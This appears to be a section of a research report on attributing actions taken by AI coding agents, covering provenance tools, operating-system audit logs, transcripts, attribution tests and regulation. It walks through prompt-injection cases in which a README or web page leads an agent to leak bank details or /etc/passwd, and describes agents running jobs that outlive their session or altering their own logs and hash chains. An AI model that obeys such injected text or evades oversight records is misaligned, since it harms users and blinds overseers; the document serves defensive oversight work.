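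In a broader test, a volunteer used a computer for 24 hours, and the researchers traced the history of 100 randomly chosen files. BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged their logs by 12.28% on average, though Firefox's log grew by 37.1%.

### Text that an agent carries forward

BEEP's method would probably miss some of the most important causes of an agent's actions. A web server can usually discard one request before it answers the next, but an agent sends much of its earlier conversation back to the model for every new decision. A README it read in its third tool call can therefore still influence its fiftieth.

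The rule BEEP uses to avoid false links makes this worse. Apache adds a line to the same log in memory after every request, which would link all requests if BEEP counted it. BEEP therefore ignores memory operations that use the same object in several units. An agent's software would typically reread the same stored messages before each model call, so BEEP would ignore the conversation as it ignores Apache's log. Lee and colleagues didn't test an AI agent, but this follows from their rule.

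Restoring the missing links would connect each tool call to all the text the model had seen before it. In the `deploy.sh` example, if 88 of the other 323 items had put text into the model's context, the list would grow from 17 candidates to 105. The remaining 235 might be library files that a compiler read without printing anything, so the investigator could reasonably check them last.

The 17 templates are the most likely source of the harmful line, but any of the 88 earlier items could have led the model to run the script. An investigator who checks only the templates may find where the line came from but miss the instruction to use it.

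When a long session no longer fits in the context window, the agent's software may replace older messages with a summary. An instruction from the README could survive in that summary after the original text is gone. The investigator needs both the summary and the messages it replaced.

### What Linux and macOS preserve

Linux gives each process a *login identifier*, which appears as `auid` in audit records. Login software normally sets it when a person signs in, and child processes inherit it. It stays the same when the person switches accounts with `sudo`.

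Audit records can distinguish an agent's actions from its developer's if the agent has its own account. When a developer starts an agent with `sudo -u agent`, the records can show both `agent` as the current user and the developer as the person who logged in. If the agent runs under the developer's account, both fields contain the developer's identity, and only the process tree can separate the agent's commands from the developer's.

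The login identifier can also be missing. Services that start with the computer normally have none, and neither do the processes they create. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, usually starts containers through such a service. An agent in a Docker container may therefore have no login identifier, even if a developer launched it from a terminal. Many ready-made audit rules skip processes without one, so they would miss that agent.

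Linux doesn't normally record every command, so someone has to turn this on before an incident. The following rule records each 64-bit program that starts, along with its parent's process number:

```
sudo auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k commands
```

Recording file access requires more rules, and it produces much more data.

On a Mac, security software can receive similar records through Apple's Endpoint Security interface. Each event describes the process, its code signature, its parent and the process responsible for its privacy requests. It also includes the original parent's process ID, which helps when that parent has exited and macOS has assigned the process a new parent. Since macOS 15.4, the interface has also reported changes to privacy consent.

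Apple includes a command for viewing these events:

```
sudo eslogger fork exec exit open close
```

`eslogger` records events only while it is running. It can record that a process opened a file, but not each read, and the interface it uses has no event for an ordinary internet connection. An investigator therefore needs a separate network log to establish that data left the Mac. The terminal that runs `eslogger` also needs Full Disk Access, so the agent should run in a different terminal application to avoid inheriting that access.

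### Transcripts and commit labels

The agent's software keeps its own records. The most useful is usually the *transcript*, which can include the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result. It may be the only local record of the text that led to an action.

An agent's transcript is easier to change than a protected system log. Agents such as Claude Code store transcripts in the user's home folder, where any process running under that account can normally edit or delete them. A transcript also records only what passed through the agent's software. If the model runs `python build.py`, the transcript will contain the command and its output, but it may not list any of the files the script opened.

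King and Chen describe the same trade-off for older software. Application logs are the easiest to understand but are easy to disable, while low-level records are harder to disable and to understand. They chose operating-system events as a compromise.

A *commit label* is a line in a project's version history that credits an agent, such as the "Co-Authored-By: Claude" that Claude Code can add. It helps people find work that involved an agent, but it doesn't show which lines of code the agent wrote. The developer can also turn it off, delete it or type it by hand, so a missing label is weak evidence that a person did the work alone.

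A cryptographic signature on the commit proves only that someone or something used the developer's signing key, which an agent in the developer's account may also be able to use.

Some systems can combine the two kinds of record. CamFlow lets a program write its log to a special file, then attaches each line to the process that wrote it. An agent could use this to add its tool calls to the provenance graph. LPM also accepts records from applications, but first checks that the application's program file is unmodified. An agent under prompt injection would pass this check, because the injected text changes what the model does without changing that file.

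### Working back from a leak

Suppose the developer's bank details appear in a public bug report at 11:30:06. A security tool on the Mac was already recording processes, files and network connections. It contains this process tree, with process numbers in brackets:

```
Terminal [501]                      09:02:11
└─ zsh [640]                        09:02:12
   ├─ cat accounts.txt [702]        09:15:40
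   └─ claude [811]                  10:41:55  (exits 10:52:30)
      ├─ zsh [905]                  10:43:08
      │  └─ cat README.md [906]     10:43:08
      ├─ zsh [931]                  10:43:21
      │  └─ cat accounts.txt [932]  10:43:21
      └─ zsh [958]                  10:44:02  (exits 10:44:02)
         └─ report.sh [959]         10:44:02
            └─ curl [1204]          11:30:05
```

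The file records add that `claude` wrote `report.txt` at 10:43:50 and that `curl`, a program for sending data over the internet, opened it at 11:30:05. The investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the system logs, transcript and remaining files before anyone restarts the agent. Check whether the Mac's clock agrees with the bug tracker's.
2. Find the process that made the connection. Here it is `curl [1204]`. Note its start time as well as its number, because the system reuses process numbers.
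3. Follow the recorded starts backward, from `curl` to `report.sh`, `zsh [958]` and `claude`. A list of running processes at 11:30 would be misleading, because `zsh [958]` had exited and macOS had given `report.sh` a new parent.
4. Trace the data separately. `curl` read `report.txt`, and the last process to write that file was `claude`.
5. List what `claude` had received by 10:43:50. This includes the README and the bank file, both of which reached it through `cat`. Anything it read later can't have affected `report.txt`.
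6. Find the matching tool calls in the transcript. Check whether the developer asked for the bug report, and look for the same request in the README and anything else the model had read.
7. Record the evidence for each conclusion, including any gap that required a guess.

The developer had also run `cat accounts.txt`, at 09:15:40. No recorded path connects that command to `report.txt`, because its output went to the Terminal window. But the developer could have copied the text and pasted it into the agent, which the transcript would show but process records might not.

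| Evidence | Developer types `cat` | Agent runs `cat` | Background job sends the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs found by following the recorded starts backward | Shell and Terminal | Agent's shell, agent, developer's shell and Terminal | The script, then the agent's shell, agent, developer's shell and Terminal |
| Parent in a later process list | Developer's shell, while `cat` runs | Agent's shell, while `cat` runs | `report.sh`, which now has a system process as its parent |
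| Login identifier, in the same case on Linux | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Where the output goes | Usually the Terminal window | Usually back to the agent | The bug tracker |
| Transcript | No tool call | The command and its output | The call that started the job, but not what it did after the agent exited |

In this case the process records are strong evidence that a job the agent started sent the bank details. The transcript should show whether the model proposed that job and whether the developer approved it. If the README contains the same instruction, its author is the most likely source, though the developer might have asked for something similar.

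A process tree can make a user's command look like the agent's, or the reverse. Claude Code lets users type shell commands directly into its interface, so a command below the agent in the tree may have been the user's choice. An agent can also use a terminal manager such as `tmux` to type into another open window. The command would then appear below that window's shell, just like one the user typed. The transcript can help in both cases, so it's worth checking even when the tree looks conclusive.

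### Linking model calls to system events

Matching a transcript to process records by hand is slow, and it depends on the agent's software keeping an accurate transcript. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. It copies the model's messages where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them, and separately records the processes, files and connections.

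AgentSight then looks for three kinds of link:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the event happens within a short window, between 100 and 500 milliseconds, after a response from the model.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the model's response also appears in the system event.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

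Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight with a coding agent that had to download and build a software project. The README sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden instruction led it to read the system file `/etc/passwd` and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37. A second model gave the sequence a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

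AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% in a test of three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling. Three runs are too few to measure such small differences precisely, but the slowdown is clearly small enough for ordinary development work.

The evidence on attribution is more limited, because the paper reports one injection attack and doesn't give a false alarm rate for harmless sessions. Two events can also be close in time without one causing the other, although Zheng and colleagues write that the three links together definitively establish causes. In the bank example, the upload happened 46 minutes after the model started the job, so timing would not have connected them. Process ancestry would have connected them if the monitor had kept following the job after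 the agent exited.

Newer systems record more of what happens between the model and the tools. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* argues that a chronological log isn't enough to analyze causes, and that records should also link instructions, retrieved text, tool calls and memories. One system it covers, PROV-AGENT, adapts a general provenance standard to include prompts, model responses and decisions.

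*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph from the user's prompt and the agent's tool calls. When one call's result supplies an argument for another, such as a file name or email address, an edge labeled with that argument connects the two calls. The system also calculates each value's depth, which is the number of untrusted sources it passed through in a row. For example, if the user names a web page, that page links to a second one, and the second supplies an email address, the address has a depth of two. The system treats an argument as hostile if it can't identify the source.

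This would narrow down the 340 candidates better than looking only at the last tool call, because it can follow a value from much earlier in the session. But knowing where the arguments came from may not explain why the model made the call. If the user mentioned `accounts.txt` and the README told the agent to open it, the file name could trace back to the user alone.

*Minos* instead uses language models to search an ordinary provenance graph. Four specialized agents work backward from a suspicious event and judge which earlier events belong to the attack. In tests on 14 attack scenarios from five public datasets, *Minos* reconstructed attacks more accurately than earlier methods and produced smaller graphs. This could save an investigator time, but it can't recover an instruction that isn't in the records.

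*Agent libOS* (2026) runs agents in an environment that records the path from a model call, through the tool and any human decision, to the final effect. It also checks whether any required part of that path is missing, which would help an investigator tell whether the record is complete. The record doesn't cover the rest of the computer, and the links in it show only which recorded step led to which, not what influenced the model.

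For that question, *Agent libOS* points to AttriGuard, which replays the agent's work under changed conditions to infer whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text. In the bank case, an investigator could similarly run the same model on the saved context with and without the README. If the model repeatedly tried to post the bank details only when the README was present, that would be good evidence that the README caused the attempts. A single replay would be weak evidence, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

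## Testing whether attribution is good enough for oversight

An investigator with process records, a transcript and a few days can often work out who acted, but someone overseeing agents may have only minutes and may have to act on whatever the records show. Most published figures on how well attribution works come from surveys that ask security staff whether they can trace their agents. A test in which the organization already knows who performed each action would be better evidence, and it is not hard to run.

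### What an overseer has to do

After a harmful action, an overseer has to stop the agent, withdraw the permission it used, correct whatever caused the action, and decide who is responsible. These jobs depend on different answers to the four questions from the first section.

| Job | Question it depends on | Evidence that would answer it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the right agent | Which program made the call? | Process records, the agent's own account, and a list of its subagents and background jobs | The overseer closes the terminal, but a job the agent started keeps running |
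| Withdraw the right permission | Whose permission did the action use? | The responsible process on a Mac, the account, and the token or role the service received | The overseer removes Terminal's Full Disk Access while the agent keeps using an access token |
| Correct the cause | Did a person or the model choose the action, and whose words prompted it? | The text the model had read, its tool calls and its saved notes | The README stays in the project and steers the next agent |
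| Assign responsibility | All four, plus who set the agent up and under what rules | The original request, the approval prompts as the user saw them, and company policy | The blame falls on whoever owns the account |

The jobs also need different levels of accuracy. Stopping an agent is urgent, and a mistake may require only a restart. Disciplining an employee can wait for weeks, but a mistake is serious.

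Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, surveyed how organizations cut off an agent's access. The survey found that 49% disable the identity the agent uses, 49% revoke its session tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 33% change access policies in real time, and 7% have no clear method. It also found that 43% of organizations ran agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity. Disabling such an identity also interrupts other work, so an overseer who isn't sure which agent is at fault has good reason to hesitate.

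### The attribution gap

In their September 2026 review of authorization for tool-using agents, Surapani and colleagues use the term *attribution gap* for calls that carry a valid credential but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls with no credential, because they pass every formal check. This is plausible, since a service would normally reject a call without a credential, while an untraceable call with a valid one looks like ordinary work.

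The gap has several causes. Agents run by different teams keep records in different formats, which makes events hard to match. An agent in the middle may drop the user's original request. Some logs may also have expired by the time anyone needs them.

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorizing agents, two of which concern attribution directly. One is that every action must be attributable to a verified chain of principals, not just to the credential that made the last call. The other is that records must resist tampering, lead back to a person, and contain enough detail to reconstruct an incident.

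They then rate how far ten families of existing mechanisms meet each requirement. The six in this table have some coverage of at least one of the two:

| Mechanism | Attributable actions | Tamper-resistant records | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials for non-human accounts | Partial | None | Production use |
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Partial | None | Production use and formal analysis |
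| Workload identity, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity | Substantial | None | Production use |
| Signed tokens that bind an agent's identity to its delegated permissions | Substantial | Substantial | Concept or prototype |
| Provenance tokens, which record the history of an action | Substantial | Substantial | Tested prototype |
| Regulatory audit | None | Partial | Established compliance practice |

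No mechanism fully meets either requirement. The identity systems already in production can help identify a program, but they don't protect the record of what it did. The two mechanisms that address both requirements are still prototypes, at least for agents, and the evidence for each comes from a single organization.

The remaining four families (access-control rules, capabilities, information-flow control and sandboxing) score "none" on both requirements. A team could therefore restrict an agent very well and still be unable to tell afterwards who had directed it.

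The ratings are judgments about the literature, not measurements. Two authors independently rated all 70 combinations, disagreed on nine and settled those by discussion. The "substantial" attribution score for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform, looks generous. The review gives this score because every call traces to the agent's role, but notes that the human sponsor is absent. It rates a tool server using OAuth only "partial", citing the same omission. Bedrock's records would help an overseer stop the agent, but would not by themselves identify the person who gave it the task.

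### Where the 28% figure comes from

Surapani and colleagues support their account of the gap with a survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The figure comes from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good security practice. The alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

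The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in its press release that 28% of respondents could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" across all environments. Strata replaced this with "a human sponsor" on its website, and the review uses the same phrase. But a respondent who could trace every action to a service account, and none to a person, could truthfully have answered yes. If respondents took the question literally, at most 28% could always trace an action to a person.

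The other survey answers are less bleak than the review suggests. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 46% of organizations could trace agents' actions in some environments, 9% could not trace them at all, and 16% were unsure. Surapani and colleagues infer that accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments if the survey is representative. But the survey counted organizations, not deployments, and the 46% could trace at least some actions.

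Baron's survey, which the alliance ran in January 2026 with 228 respondents, appears to contradict the 28%, since 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator. However, only 25% agreed strongly, close to the earlier result, and the question was not about all environments. The same respondents were less confident about telling agents from people, and only 32% said they could do so "very clearly". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action* (2026) reports this as 68% who cannot clearly distinguish the two, but some of that 68% may have been able to do so fairly clearly.

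Aembit, another company that sells identity software for agents, paid for Baron's survey. Neither survey included a check of respondents' records, so both measure respondents' confidence more than their ability.

### A test with known answers

An organization can check its own records in a few days. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Choose actions that both people and agents perform, such as reading a configuration file, changing a database entry or publishing code.
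2. Have people perform 200 of these actions and agents perform another 200. Match them, so that each pair uses the same command, account and host application. Otherwise the analyst could score well just by knowing what kind of work agents usually do.
3. Keep the list of correct answers where neither the agents nor the analyst can read it.
4. Ask the analyst to label each action using only the organization's normal records, in the time a real overseer would have.
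5. Compare the labels with the correct answers.

Suppose the analyst identifies 188 of the agent actions and wrongly attributes 6 human actions to an agent.

| | Labeled "agent" | Labeled "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 188 | 12 | 200 |
| Human actions | 6 | 194 | 200 |

*Recall*, the share of agent actions that the analyst found, was 188 ÷ 200 = 94%. *Precision*, the share of "agent" labels that were correct, was 188 ÷ (188 + 6) = 97%. Both look good enough for most purposes.

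But agents performed half the actions in the test, and they may perform far fewer in real work. Suppose they perform 5% of 10,000 actions, and the analyst is exactly as good as before:

- Agents perform 500 actions, and the analyst correctly labels 94% of them: 500 × 0.94 = 470.
- People perform 9,500 actions, and the analyst wrongly labels 3% of them, the same rate as 6 out of 200: 9,500 × 0.03 = 285.
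- Precision is therefore 470 ÷ (470 + 285) = 470 ÷ 755, or about 62%.

More than a third of the actions labeled "agent" were taken by people, so the labels would be a poor basis for suspending an agent automatically. They would still be useful for choosing which actions to examine, because they narrow 10,000 actions down to 755 and miss only 30 of the 500 that agents took.

The error changes direction as agents do more of the work:

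| Share of actions that agents perform | "Agent" labels that are correct | "Human" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5% | 62% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 97% | 6% |
| 80% | 99% | 20% |

In a team whose agents perform 80% of the actions, one in five actions that the records appear to attribute to a person was performed by an agent. A manager there should worry more about blaming an innocent employee than about suspending a harmless agent. The organization needs a rough estimate of its agents' share of actions before it can interpret the test.

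Six mistakes are also too few to measure the error rate well. With 6 errors in 200 human actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 6.4% (a 95% confidence interval). If agents take 5% of the actions, precision could then be anywhere from roughly 44% to 82%. With 60 errors in 2,000 human actions, the precision range would narrow to about 56% to 68%. When agents take only a small share of the actions, it is therefore worth including many more human actions than agent actions in the test.

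This test covers only whether an agent performed the action. The analyst should also identify which agent acted, what permission it used, who or what chose the action, and where the instruction came from. Each answer needs a separate score because records that reliably distinguish agents from people could still fail to distinguish one agent from another.

### Cases the simple test misses

Matched actions are easy cases because one person or one agent runs a command that takes effect immediately. The cases below are harder and resemble the incidents an overseer is likely to investigate.

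| Case | How to stage it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Hide a harmless instruction in material the agent has to read | The source of the instruction, and the attempted action even if something blocked it |
| Shared terminal | Have a person and an agent take turns in one terminal, with the person editing some of the agent's commands | Who chose each command, including those that both of them shaped |
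| Subagents | Have an agent pass part of its task to a subagent | Both agents and the person who made the original request |
| Delayed jobs | Have an agent schedule a job, then withdraw the task before the job runs | The agent that scheduled the job, and whether withdrawal stopped it |
| Records the agent can change | On a disposable computer, tell the agent to delete or edit its own logs | An intact copy elsewhere, and the attempt to change the original |

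For injected instructions, Surapani and colleagues suggest having an agent summarize ten emails, one of which tells it to forward a thread to an outside address. The simple test would count the label "agent" as a success, and the label is correct, but it wouldn't lead the overseer to the email containing the instruction.

Another proposed test checks whether cancelling a task ends the agent's access. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels the task after 45 minutes, and the agent tries another query at minute 50. The earlier queries should succeed and the last should fail. The tester should also cancel while a query is running, because some systems only block new calls. The test should include jobs the agent scheduled for later, since an overseer who believes the agent has stopped may not look for them.

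Each handover to a subagent can weaken the link between an action and the original request. Besanson calls this attribution dilution and proposes a trace tree that preserves the link through every agent. Besanson also built a prototype that checks whether an auditor can determine which rules applied to each recorded action and what happened when the system checked them. The check covers only recorded actions, so a tester still has to compare the trace with an independent list to find missing actions.

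A common protection against altered logs is a *hash chain*, in which each record contains a code calculated from the record before it. If an agent changes an old record, the codes after it no longer match. But an agent that controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, or delete the latest records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The system should therefore send new records, or at least the latest code, to a computer the agent can't write to. This protects only actions that were logged, so it doesn't help if the agent can turn off logging before it acts.

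More complete logs can be a valuable target for attackers because they may contain the user's full request, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who can read the logs and for what purpose.

Averaging these cases with the easy ones would hide failures. In the invented test, the analyst labeled 382 of 400 actions correctly, or 95.5%. If the organization added ten hard cases and the analyst failed all of them, the overall score would still be about 93%. The organization should report results separately for each kind of hard case, along with the time the analyst took. Surapani and colleagues' checklist also covers whether the system produces the trace itself or someone has to assemble it by hand. Manual assembly may take too long when an agent is still running.

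### Responsibility and causation

Someone might object that there is no need to find out who acted, because the person who starts an agent is responsible for whatever it does. This rule of responsibility has some merit because it is simple and gives users a reason to restrict their agents before starting them.

But assigning responsibility only settles who must answer for the harm, and an overseer also needs causal attribution to find out what produced it. Suppose three developers' bank details end up in public bug reports. One developer pasted them in by mistake, another's agent misread a vague request, and the third's agent followed instructions in a README. All three are responsible under the rule, but the remedies are different. The second developer needs to limit the agent to a narrower folder, and everyone who uses the third developer's project needs a warning about the README. The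 overseer also can't tell from the user's name which process to stop or which token to revoke.

Most organizations don't seem to follow the rule. Baron asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, and only 6% of respondents named the user who had initiated the action. The most common answers were security or IT teams (28%) and development or engineering teams (25%), while 15% were unsure. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but a company that wants to apply it should tell its staff in advance.

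A record that always names the user can even make the rule harder to apply. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents running commands with a user's authorization undermine *non-repudiation*, the assurance that people can't credibly deny what they did. If the user's actions and the agent's look the same in the log, an employee who deleted a database can blame the agent, and an employee whose agent deleted it can't prove that the agent did it.

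Like a signed commit, a signed delegation from Alice can show that her key authorized `deploy-agent`, but not that she wanted it to delete the database. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't establish what a user intended. They suggest asking a person to confirm consequential actions or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

Finding the cause of an action doesn't excuse the user either. An engineer who turned off approvals may still be responsible for the actions the model then selected. Better logging would have settled the facts of the Kiro dispute, but people would still have had to judge whether the user was responsible.

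### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Surapani and colleagues summarize the main articles:

- **Article 12** requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace what it did.
- **Article 14** requires measures that let people monitor the system, intervene and interrupt it.
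- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the logs.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

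Surapani and colleagues explain that a system in an Annex III area may fall outside the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves finished human work, as long as it doesn't materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people can't use this exemption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the requirements for products may be limited where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission is due to provide details by 2 August 2027.

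These articles would therefore normally not require logging for a coding agent that summarizes project notes in Terminal. They probably would require it for the recruiter's CV-scoring model from the first section, starting in December 2027, because that model evaluates job applicants. Other rules may require records sooner. Surapani and colleagues mention the audit requirements for US health data and payment cards, though these rules assume a single application rather than a chain of agents.

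The Act also requires outcomes, such as traceability, without specifying how to achieve them. Surapani and colleagues stress that it doesn't mandate their seven requirements. A company might conceivably satisfy Article 12 with logs that don't distinguish an agent from its user, but it would then struggle to show that an overseer could interrupt the right one. Surapani and colleagues also argue that a consent screen before the work starts is not enough for oversight, because a person must be able to stop the agent partway through.

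Besanson proposes turning such duties into checks that run alongside the agent. A company would translate Article 14 into a rule, such as requiring a person to approve certain purchases, and the software would enforce the rule and record the result. Besanson says this doesn't certify legal compliance, because the company may have misunderstood what the regulator wants.

### US standards work

US standards work is at an earlier stage and imposes no duties. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with commercial products.

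Their proposals cover much of what an overseer needs. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, and delegation records would link each agent to a particular user. Logs would record each action under the agent's own identity. The project would also track where prompts and other input came from, which could help identify whose words led to an action.

The paper only raises the questions of how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way and how to link those actions to a person's authorization, although Surapani and colleagues describe it as calling for logs that resist tampering by agents. Even in a tamper-proof log, an agent's statement of its intent would be weak evidence, because it may not mention everything that influenced the model.

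Booth and colleagues would start with agents inside organizations, including those that develop software, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so their initial work would not cover the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. NIST's blog post acknowledges that consumer services are harder, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to recognize it. For agents on a user's own computer, the post recommends running each one in a sandbox or another restricted environment and giving it its own identity, tied to its user.

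Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By November 2026, the NCCoE had posted a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and was accepting more, but it had not yet listed the project's planned practice guide there. The page now uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) where the concept paper used "AI", so finding the guide may require searching for both terms.
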